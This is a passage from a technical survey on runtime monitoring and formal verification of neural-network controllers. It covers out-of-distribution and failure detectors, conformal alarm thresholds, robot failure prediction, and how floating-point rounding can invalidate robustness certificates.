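The aircraft has no independent measurement of its true position, so this monitor uses only the network's estimates. This works because the starting position is known, each estimate determines a command, and each command moves the modelled aircraft in a predictable way. But the monitor then depends on that model. If the tyres slip on a wet taxiway, the aircraft may leave the taxiway even though every estimate passes the monitor's check. The system still needs a separate check that the aircraft moves as predicted.

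The assumption can also guide testing. For an aircraft that is well to one side and turning further away, it allows three combinations of position and heading, all of which make the controller turn back. Testers can accept any of the three instead of requiring the exact answer.

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images to estimate how often the monitor would intervene. In their probabilistic model, the aircraft with the monitor never violated either safety requirement. However, the probability that the network breaks the assumption at some point tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, even for the more accurate of two versions of the network. The aircraft therefore needs a fallback, such as stopping on the taxiway, and has to use it in time.

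### Testing whether predicted probabilities still fit

A single reading can refute a model that predicts an exact distance, but refuting a model that predicts probabilities usually takes more than one. If a warehouse model gives a 10 per cent chance that an aisle is blocked, one blocked aisle is no surprise, but thirty in a hundred would be. Shields that calculate risks from such models can permit actions that are too risky if the probabilities are wrong.

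*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's prediction with what happens at each step. It scores every prediction, for instance with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so a perfect prediction scores zero. The warehouse model gives each aisle a 10 per cent chance of being blocked, so it scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 when the aisle is clear and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 when it is blocked. The average score tends towards 0.18 if 10 per cent of aisles really are blocked, and towards 0.50 if 30 per cent are.

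The monitor calculates an interval around the average score so far. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, this interval contains the true expected score at every step of the run. An ordinary 95 per cent interval gives this assurance only if the data are checked once. If an operator recalculated it after every step, it would eventually miss the true score.

Even a good model can score poorly when outcomes are random. If half of all aisles were blocked at random, a perfect model would average 0.50. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare two models on the same observations. When 30 per cent of aisles are blocked, a model that predicts 30 per cent averages 0.42 and the old one averages 0.50. The monitor can report that the old model is worse once the interval for the difference excludes zero.

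They tested this on eight small benchmark systems by corrupting the model and comparing it with the true probabilities. When the corruption made likely events unlikely, the monitor detected it after an average of 29 to 52 observations, depending on the benchmark. With milder random errors, it needed about 71 to 105 observations on five benchmarks and reached no decision within 1,000 steps on the other three. Each step took about a quarter of a millisecond, even with a million possible outcomes.

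Some errors in a model don't affect its safety proof. For example, a proof may depend on the system never leaving a certain group of states, but not on the exact probabilities within that group. Henzinger and colleagues offer a weighted version of the monitor that counts exits from the group more heavily. In a small example of this kind, it detected the mismatch between model and system sooner than the unweighted monitor. The weighted monitor's designers have to know which transitions the proof relies on.

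The monitor also needs to observe the system's full state. It tests the average over all past steps, so a long good record can hide a recent change. If the warehouse model scores 0.18 for 10,000 steps and then 0.50 for the next 100, its average rises only to 0.183. Operators worried about sudden changes would have to restart the monitor regularly.

### Choosing among several verified models

When a check refutes the only verified model, the system has to use its fallback. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepare for this by verifying several models in advance. While the system runs, the policy may choose only actions that are safe under every model not yet ruled out. ModelPlex monitors compare each model with the observations and rule out those that don't fit.

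Suppose the robot's designers have verified three models, in which the obstacle stands still or approaches at a constant 0.5 or 1.0 m/s. For passive safety at full speed, these models require thresholds of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 m, so the robot starts with the largest, 0.30 m. From 0.50 m away, it drives at 1.0 m/s for 0.1 s. The models predict distances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 m. If an exact sensor reads 0.35 m, only the model with an obstacle speed of 0.5 m/s remains, and the threshold drops to 0.25 m. The robot can now keep driving with a proof, although the same reading forced it to use its fallback earlier.

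Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the original models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under every remaining model. They also describe a version that chooses safe actions to rule out models. If every wrong model can be tested by a safe action in every state, this version eventually keeps only the accurate one.

They generate the alternatives offline with updates that change a model, its controller and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the motion, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. The method is therefore limited to differences that somebody anticipated.

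In a simulated cruise-control system, an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration. The factor varied between episodes but stayed constant within each one. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while an earlier method that relied on one model had 204. The experiments assumed that the set of models contained the true one, so they support the theorem but don't show how often designers would manage to include the true model.

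Someone who has stood still for ten seconds may start walking, so the robot can't safely discard every model in which the person moves. In another simulation, a car had to get through an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian at a crossing. Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models when the car moved on to the second task.

If none of the models is accurate, the observations may eventually refute them all. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it permits every action. The safety theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the set contains an accurate model. A real robot needs an additional rule that gives control to the fallback as soon as the set is empty.

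## Can a monitor recognise inputs that the audit did not cover?

An audit of a neural network covers a set of inputs, and a monitor can sometimes check exactly whether a new input belongs to that set. The proof for the water tank covers levels from 0 to 1.5 m, so the check takes two comparisons, and a gauge reading of 1.6 m fails it. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so checking a box of permitted values takes ten comparisons. If the proof covers several boxes, the monitor looks for one that contains the input. If none does, the system has to use its fallback or accept an unproven output.

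### Why images have no simple boundary

Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a list of limits on pixel values. Auditors could let every pixel take any value, but *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the verifier then always finds counterexamples that no camera on a road would produce, such as images without any texture. Auditors could instead limit each pixel to a narrow range around its value in a recorded image, but this excludes realistic images. If the camera moves slightly, an edge shifts to the next pixel, which may change from black to white and put the new image outside the ranges around every recorded image.

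Their solution is to put the box inside the network:

1. They run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer near the output.
2. A verifier examines only the remaining layers and tries to prove the property for every combination of values within those ranges.
3. During operation, a monitor checks that each neuron stays within its range. If a neuron's recorded values lie between −0.1 and 0.6, a value of 0.7 triggers an alarm.

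The paper tests this on an Audi network that suggests where a car should drive next, using images from one stretch of German motorway. It proves that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but it could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead on such bends.

The monitor can check exactly whether neuron values lie inside this box, but the box is defined by neuron values instead of images, so a picture of thick fog might produce values within every range. The proof would still limit the network's output, but that output could be wrong for the real road. The proof also relies on a second network to decide whether the road bends to the right. If that network misses such a bend in 2 per cent of all images, the proof does not cover those images.

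### How detectors score unfamiliar inputs

Without a proven region, engineers can use out-of-distribution detection to try to identify inputs from a different distribution than the training data. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The correct answer is not available during operation, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, so the score has to be indirect.

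The network's own confidence is a poor score for recognising inputs that the audit did not cover. In one experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits was given 10,000 pictures of clothes. For about 4,000 of them, it gave some digit a probability of at least 95 per cent.

A feature-distance detector uses the values in one of the network's late layers, called features. It raises an alarm if an input's features are too far from the average of every known class. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

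D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the list of features, μ is the class average and Σ describes how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above average, D is about 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, D is about 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

This method misses differences that the network never learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The ranking score for telling dogs from the known classes was 0.537, barely better than guessing. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the ranking score by over 10 percentage points on average.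 But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked worse for others, and designers don't know in advance which kind the system will meet.

An activation-pattern monitor records only which neurons are active. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), the monitor stores the patterns produced by correctly classified training images in each class. It raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a chosen number of neurons. Suppose the stored patterns are 0110 and 0111, and the monitor tolerates one difference. The pattern 1110 passes, but 1001 triggers an alarm because it differs from both in at least three places.

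They tested this on a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19 per cent of its validation images. The last column below follows from that rate and the other two columns.

| Differences tolerated | Images that triggered an alarm | Alarms where the classifier was wrong | Share of all errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | About 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | About 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | About 16% |

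A higher tolerance makes each alarm more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor then misses most errors. The monitor also ignores how strongly a neuron is active, so an activation far above any seen in training can still produce a familiar pattern.

A detector based on reconstruction error uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. The detector raises an alarm if the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version is too large. This assumes that an autoencoder trained on normal data will rebuild abnormal data badly, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that it can rebuild some anomalies well, even far outside the training data. For example, suppose every training input is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1. An autoencoder can compress each pair to one number and rebuild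 it by writing that number twice. It would then rebuild the pair (100, 100) perfectly, so the detector would not raise an alarm.

Engineers can also train several models on different samples of the data and raise an alarm if the variance of their outputs is too large. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning policies, explains that such models often disagree more where they had little training data. But they can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, if five models all miss a glass door and estimate 2 m of free space, the variance is zero and the monitor raises no alarm. Li, Lu and colleagues likewise conclude that combining models does not solve the basic problem.

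### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration sets a detector's threshold from recorded scores. Suppose engineers run the detector on 99 normal inputs that it was not trained on, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. A new normal input causes a false alarm if it scores above the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 inputs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This bound holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

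A stricter limit needs more data. With 99 scores, the strictest possible limit is 1 per cent, which puts the threshold at the largest score. A limit of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999. The limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the sets of 99 inputs that the engineers could have collected. If the scores vary continuously and the limit is 5 per cent, about one set in ten produces a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 8 per cent.

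The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, because the calibration uses only normal inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the same 5 per cent limit on false alarms and miss about 95 per cent of failures. To limit missed failures in the same way, engineers would need a sample of failures exchangeable with future ones, which they can't collect for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

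The guarantee also fails if the distribution changes. For example, if new lighting raises the scores of harmless images until half of them exceed the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is 50 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit. The extra alarms may still be useful because they alert the operator to the new lighting.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A policy can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that got 93.7 per cent of ordinary test images right, and 80.4 per cent right when their brightness was doubled. A monitor that rejected all the brighter images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, while accepting the 6.3 per cent of ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

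One study compared how well six monitors detect unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs. It tested them in 54 scenarios, combining 27 datasets with two network designs. The unfamiliar inputs were images of new classes, images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and adversarial attacks.

They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by giving it the true labels. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, this detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in over half the scenarios. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or attacked, and it also rejected many correct outputs.

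The choice of task also changed which monitor looked best. A monitor that checks neuron values against recorded boxes detected the largest share of errors, but not of unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they detect. They also found that leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the average share of errors detected from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

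Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful when the audit was a test campaign, because it can help show when conditions have moved away from those the testers sampled.

### Why most alarms can be false

If failures are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 leads to a failure, and a detector catches 99 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Among a million inputs:

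- 100 lead to a failure, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and 9,999 of them trigger a false alarm.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent. Conformal calibration needs at least 9,999 scores from normal inputs to guarantee a rate that low.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does after each one. If the detector checks ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means an unnecessary alarm about every ten seconds. A robot could slow down briefly each time, but it couldn't call a person that often. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many false ones, but it would also delay the response by 0.2 s, the time between the first image and the third. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time, so the states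 counted as recoverable would have to allow for this distance.

### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its users expect it to attempt new tasks, so a detector that treated everything unfamiliar as a failure would stop it constantly. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of runs on tasks they have trained on, but only 30 to 60 per cent on new ones. The paper proposes a detector that learns from both successful and failed runs:

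1. The researchers run the policy on several tasks and label each complete run as a success or a failure.
2. They train a small network, with only one or two layers, to predict failure from the features in the policy's last layer.
3. They use conformal calibration on successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of a run. For exchangeable runs, this limits the chance of a false alarm at any time during a successful run.

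The next table gives ranking scores averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. The researchers left the new tasks out of the detector's training.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance between features | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours among features, by angle | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Learned out-of-distribution detector (LogpZO) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
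| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Small trained network, scoring each moment separately | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Small trained network with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The trained networks were hardly better than feature distance on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on new ones. They also added less than a millisecond per prediction, while sampling ten actions made one policy take 2.2 times as long. With a score of 0.78, the detector still ranks more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly. The threshold was also calibrated on familiar tasks, so its false-alarm limit doesn't formally apply to new ones.

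On a real robot arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, and the version without memory again ranked runs best. A well-functioning robot would fail in far fewer than half its runs. In one simulated benchmark, the researchers left out a task because the policy succeeded 98 per cent of the time. If a detector caught 80 per cent of the failures on such a task and raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of successful runs, only about 14 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

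A correct alarm can also come too late. In two real-robot examples from *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, although many alarms in simulation came early in the run. *FailureSpot* (2026) has people mark when each failed run first departs from its task, then measures how accurately a detector classifies each moment instead of only the whole run.

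*VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores exceeds its own conformal threshold. One score reliably detects many failures, including dangerous behaviour, and the other can detect failures earlier because it doesn't depend on erratic movements. *VLA-FAIL* tests the combination on six real-world tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy. False alarms from the two scores can add up, so limiting each score's false-alarm rate to 5 per cent gives a combined limit of 10 per cent.

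Knowing the type of failure could help a robot choose its fallback, but current methods identify the type poorly on new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested how well the type could be identified after a detector's first alarm. On a real robot, the version that did best on familiar tasks was correct 57.2 per cent of the time on those tasks, averaged over the failure types. On new tasks it was correct 15.8 per cent of the time, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered examples makes them more robust to changes such as new tasks.

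Some driving models also write a short explanation of each planned manoeuvre, which gives a monitor something else to check. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations from one such model, each with its planned path. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, mostly for describing something that the camera images did not support. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the path did not match the explanation. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

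The automatic monitor uses a language model to judge whether the path matches the explanation. Adding information about the road lanes raised its F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model. The F1 score combines the share of mismatches detected with the share of alarms that are correct. False alarms were still common. The monitor also can't detect a mistake that appears in both the explanation and the path. If the driving model wrongly places another vehicle in its own lane and plans to follow it at a distance, the path matches the explanation and passes the check.

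## Can a network proved safe behave differently when it runs?

A deployed network can produce a different output from the one in the proof, even for an input well inside the set that the audit covered. Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every multiplication and addition, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function from the verified one. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but an auditor who relies on the proof has to show that it is.

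### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Single precision (float32), the default in the main machine-learning libraries, keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and double precision (float64) keeps 53 (about sixteen decimal digits).

Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, single precision (float32) can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. Szász and colleagues point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. Double precision has the same problem at 2⁵³, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Their example assumes rounding down, but the usual rounding to the nearest number gives the same results.

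Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. Two programs that implement the same formula can therefore return different answers.

Rounding can also break a property that the exact function has. SoftSign, which some networks apply to each neuron's value, is x/(|x| + 1), and it always rises as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two inputs for which the float32 version falls as x rises. At x = 15, it returns 15/16, or 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the exact denominator is 16.00000286, but float32 rounds this up to 16.00000381. The division then gives 0.93749994, slightly less than at x = 15. A proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the float32 program.

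### How parallel hardware changes the order

A neuron in a large network may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor divides such a sum among many threads that run at the same time. If each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run.

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) computed the same sum ten times with parallel code on an ordinary processor and got five different results, ranging from 2.3542548638889717 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3542548638889731 × 10⁻⁷. When they forced the program to add the numbers in a fixed order, all ten results were identical.

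A program that gives the same result every time on one machine may give a different result on another. Libraries for graphics processors contain many versions of matrix multiplication and choose one based on the processor and matrix sizes. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on one device typically agree, but nothing guarantees that two processor architectures use the same version. The matrix units in Nvidia's chips also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that the hardware and runtime software together determine the order of operations, so the model's author doesn't control it.

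These differences begin in the last digits, but they can change a decision when two outputs are nearly equal. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) studied a linear classifier and several graph neural networks. It found that the order of addition alone could make a classifier misclassify an unaltered input, especially near a decision boundary, and that standard tests can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6 per cent if they ignore this effect.

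### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the verified model, with input x and parameters θ, and r(x; θ, E) for the deployed model. E is the deployment environment, including every hardware and software detail that can affect the result. If the order of operations can vary, r gives the set of all possible outputs. A proof about the deployed model has to cover the whole set.

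A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of f, and practically sound if they contain every output that r can produce. Many verifiers carefully account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to keep their bounds on f correct. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't make it practically sound either, unless the deployed network also uses it.

The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ shows why. Its exact value is 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is at least 1, but a computer that adds the numbers from left to right in double precision returns 0.

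Szász and colleagues examined what this means for interval arithmetic. A careful implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact value, whatever order the verifier uses. Whether it also contains the deployed computer's answer depends on the order:

- If the verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, every step is exact and the interval is [1, 1]. A deployed computer that uses the other order returns 0, which is outside the interval.
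- If the verifier calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the first addition gives the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], because double precision can't represent the number in between. The subtraction then gives [0, 2], which contains both possible answers.

They prove that if the environment allows every order, there is always some input and some order in the verifier for which the interval misses a possible output. Linear bound propagation has the same weakness because it reduces to interval arithmetic when the inputs are constants and the network only adds them.

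If a deployed network always adds numbers in one known order, interval arithmetic stays sound as long as the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order varies, the verifier can still get valid bounds by using an order that produces the lowest possible output for the lower bound and one that produces the highest for the upper bound. These orders are hard to find. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

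### When the proof carries over

An auditor doesn't need to know the order if the margin is larger than any error that rounding could cause. Suppose a robot's network gives one score to "stop" and another to "drive", and the robot takes the action with the higher score. A verifier has proved that, for every input in a certain set, "stop" leads by at least 0.004. In the worst case, rounding lowers the score for "stop" and raises the score for "drive", so the auditor has to subtract both errors:

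| Largest error in each score | Lead that remains | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 − 0.001 − 0.001 = 0.002 | Yes |
| 0.003 | 0.004 − 0.003 − 0.003 = −0.002 | No |

In general, the verified margin must exceed the sum of the largest possible errors in the two scores. These error limits must hold for every input in the set and every order the deployment might use. Running both versions on 10,000 test inputs shows only the largest error on those inputs. If the condition fails, the robot may still stop every time, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

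Numerical analysis provides a suitable limit. Let u be the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in float32, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of n products,

error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

apart from a minute extra term for results very close to zero. The limit holds for every order of addition, so the auditor doesn't have to search for the worst one. The price is that the limit is often much larger than the actual error.

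If a neuron adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 50, the limit on the rounding error in float32 is about 0.003. An error of that size in each score would use up the robot's margin of 0.004. Because the limit depends on the products' absolute values rather than their sum, it can be large compared with the score when positive and negative products nearly cancel. In half precision (float16), u is about 0.0005 and the limit rises to about 31, which is too large to be useful here.

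In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) warn that verifying a network on a slightly larger set of inputs than necessary doesn't guarantee its robustness when it runs. For example, a network verified for input changes of up to 0.1 may not be robust to changes of up to 0.09999. In exact arithmetic, a tiny change in the input causes only a tiny change in the output. With rounding, the output can jump by a fixed amount however small the input change is, so verifying extra inputs doesn't ensure that the gap between the network's output scores is large enough to withstand rounding error.

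### Certification that allows for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds the margin condition into a fast check for classifiers. The check uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, if the lead at an input is greater than Lε, no other input within a distance ε can change the answer. Murray's version for floating point requires

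observed lead − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds how much rounding can change the lead at the original input, and E₂ does the same for every other input within ε. Both are needed because L describes only the exact network. Subtracting E₁ from the observed lead gives a lower bound on the exact lead at the original input. Subtracting Lε as well gives a lower bound on the exact lead at any input within ε, and then subtracting E₂ gives a lower bound on the floating-point lead at that input.

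For example, suppose the observed lead is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3. Then Lε is 0.36, which leaves 0.14 for rounding. If E₁ is 0.05 and E₂ is 0.06, the input passes with 0.03 to spare. If E₂ is 0.10, it fails.

The certifier calculates how far rounding can move the neuron values by working through the network one layer at a time:

1. It checks that no value in the layer can exceed the largest number the format can hold, because the error formula would then no longer apply.
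2. It multiplies the largest error from the previous layer by the most that this layer can amplify it.
3. It adds the largest new rounding error that the layer itself can cause.

If each layer can double the incoming error and add 0.0001 of its own, the error limit is 0.0001 after one layer, 0.0003 after two and 0.0007 after three. The actual error is usually much smaller. Before deployment, an auditor can run the same network in float64 and measure the difference between the float32 and float64 values at the original input. Adding the small error limit for float64 to this difference gives a much tighter limit on the float32 error at that input. The auditor can't measure every nearby input, but can also use the size of the neuron values in the float64 run to tighten E₂.

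Murray proved the theory in the Rocq theorem prover, which checks every step mechanically. The proof assumes some standard facts about matrix norms. The certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified, so a bug could produce a false certificate even though the theorem is true. Murray checked that the exact-arithmetic part reproduces the results of an earlier, formally verified certifier, and audited the rest by hand.

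Murray developed both the proof and the program with the help of generative AI. This matters less for the proof, because Rocq rejects invalid steps, but a person still has to check that the theorem states what it should. The machine-checked version also assumes the computer adds each sum in sequence, and the extension to other orders relies on the textbook result.

### What the certificates cost

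Murray tested the method on six networks with five to twelve hidden layers and compared it with ERAN on the five that classify images. To Murray's knowledge, ERAN is the only other public verifier for networks of this size that accounts for floating-point execution. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won the last two verification competitions, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the tool certified as robust.

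| Task | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32, worst-case limits | Murray, float32, with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
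| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |
| HIGGS (particle-physics data) | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Murray's method lost less than 4 percentage points on five of the six tasks when it allowed for rounding, even with the worst-case limits. On CIFAR-10 it lost 19 points, and the measurements recovered more than half of them. The main reason for the larger loss is that the CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the changes that the certificate has to cover. The ratio is about 207, against 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network, which lost less than 1 point. Larger inputs produce larger rounding errors, while a small ε leaves a small exact margin to compare them with. The size of the network doesn't explain the difference, since both networks have the same hidden layers.

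Allowing for rounding also loses more certificates when layers are wider. On HIGGS, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss of certified inputs from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Using the measurements recovered about four-fifths of that loss. The number format matters much more than the width. In float64, allowing for rounding lost no certificates, while in float16 the method certified nothing.

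The table's ERAN results come from a version that Murray modified in ERAN's favour. The original float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. The modified version underestimates the rounding error in additions and had to cover a smaller set of input changes than Murray's tool, but it still lost most of its certificates on three networks. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers. Murray's method allows for rounding only in the final lead.

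Murray's tool was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop after a calculation of at most a few minutes for each network. ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor. However, all six networks came from a training method designed for Lipschitz certification, which probably favours Murray's tool. The results don't show that it would beat ERAN on networks trained in the ordinary way.

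Auditors can also try to verify the network's program code with general software verifiers, which analyse each floating-point operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small programs with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, specialised methods such as Murray's are more practical, but they cover far fewer kinds of program.

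### How far ordinary networks are at risk

Murray also searched for certificates that rounding makes false, using three ordinary float32 networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certificates came from the earlier certifier, whose formal verification assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

Murray first looked for any false certificate, starting from test images and moving towards a decision boundary. The search stopped after finding 30 for each network. In each case, the certifier had approved an input even though the network gave a different answer for another input within the certified distance. But these distances were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, at least 70,000 times smaller than the three networks' standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

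Murray then took every test image that the certifier approved at the standard distance and searched for a nearby image that the network would classify differently, but found none. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most of the certified images pass by a wide margin. The certifier also overestimates how much a change in the input can affect the scores, which leaves more margin for rounding errors.

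This is good evidence that rounding seldom invalidates a conservative certificate for an ordinary image in a network of this kind, although the search can miss cases where it does. The networks were small, and Murray ran them one operation at a time with standard rounding. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, departs from the standard by replacing extremely small float32 results with zero. Murray extended the theory to allow for this, but hasn't yet checked the extension in Rocq.

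Jia and Rinard got much less reassuring results with a more precise verifier. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range on MNIST and 2/255 of it on CIFAR-10. The verifier, MIPVerify, is meant to find the exact limit of a network's robustness, so its certificates may leave no room for rounding errors. They dimmed 32 images from each dataset until the verifier only just accepted them. They then tested each image with five ways of computing the network's convolutions and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

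A less precise verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify these borderline cases. As verifiers become more precise, they lose this accidental protection against rounding errors unless their designers explicitly allow for them.

Borderline inputs are also more likely to matter in a running system than in a test set. A robot making ten decisions a second processes more than three times as many inputs in an hour as the MNIST test set contains. As it approaches an obstacle, it must pass through the region where its preferred action changes from "drive" to "stop". Lower precision also increases the danger. In float16, Murray found false certificates at distances of up to 0.009, only about 16 times smaller than the standard distance for CIFAR-10.

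Someone who controls the weights can also build a network to exploit the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic. The results for ordinary networks therefore offer little reassurance about a model from an untrusted source.

A change from "stop" to "drive" is less dangerous if the robot has a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The shield still needs enough margin to cover its own rounding errors, but a comparison between a distance and a threshold is much easier to analyse than a neural network.

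If the system relies on the network's proof instead, a runtime monitor can check the margin for each new input. Murray's worst-case version needs only the input, the network's scores and precomputed constants. It took less than 8 milliseconds per input in the tests, which would fit into the robot's 100-millisecond control cycle. The engineers could set ε to the largest expected sensor error and switch to the fallback whenever the margin is too small. The result would apply only if the robot runs the network with the weights and number format that the check assumes, and conversion or quantization can change both.

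## How do conversion, compilation and quantization change a verified model?

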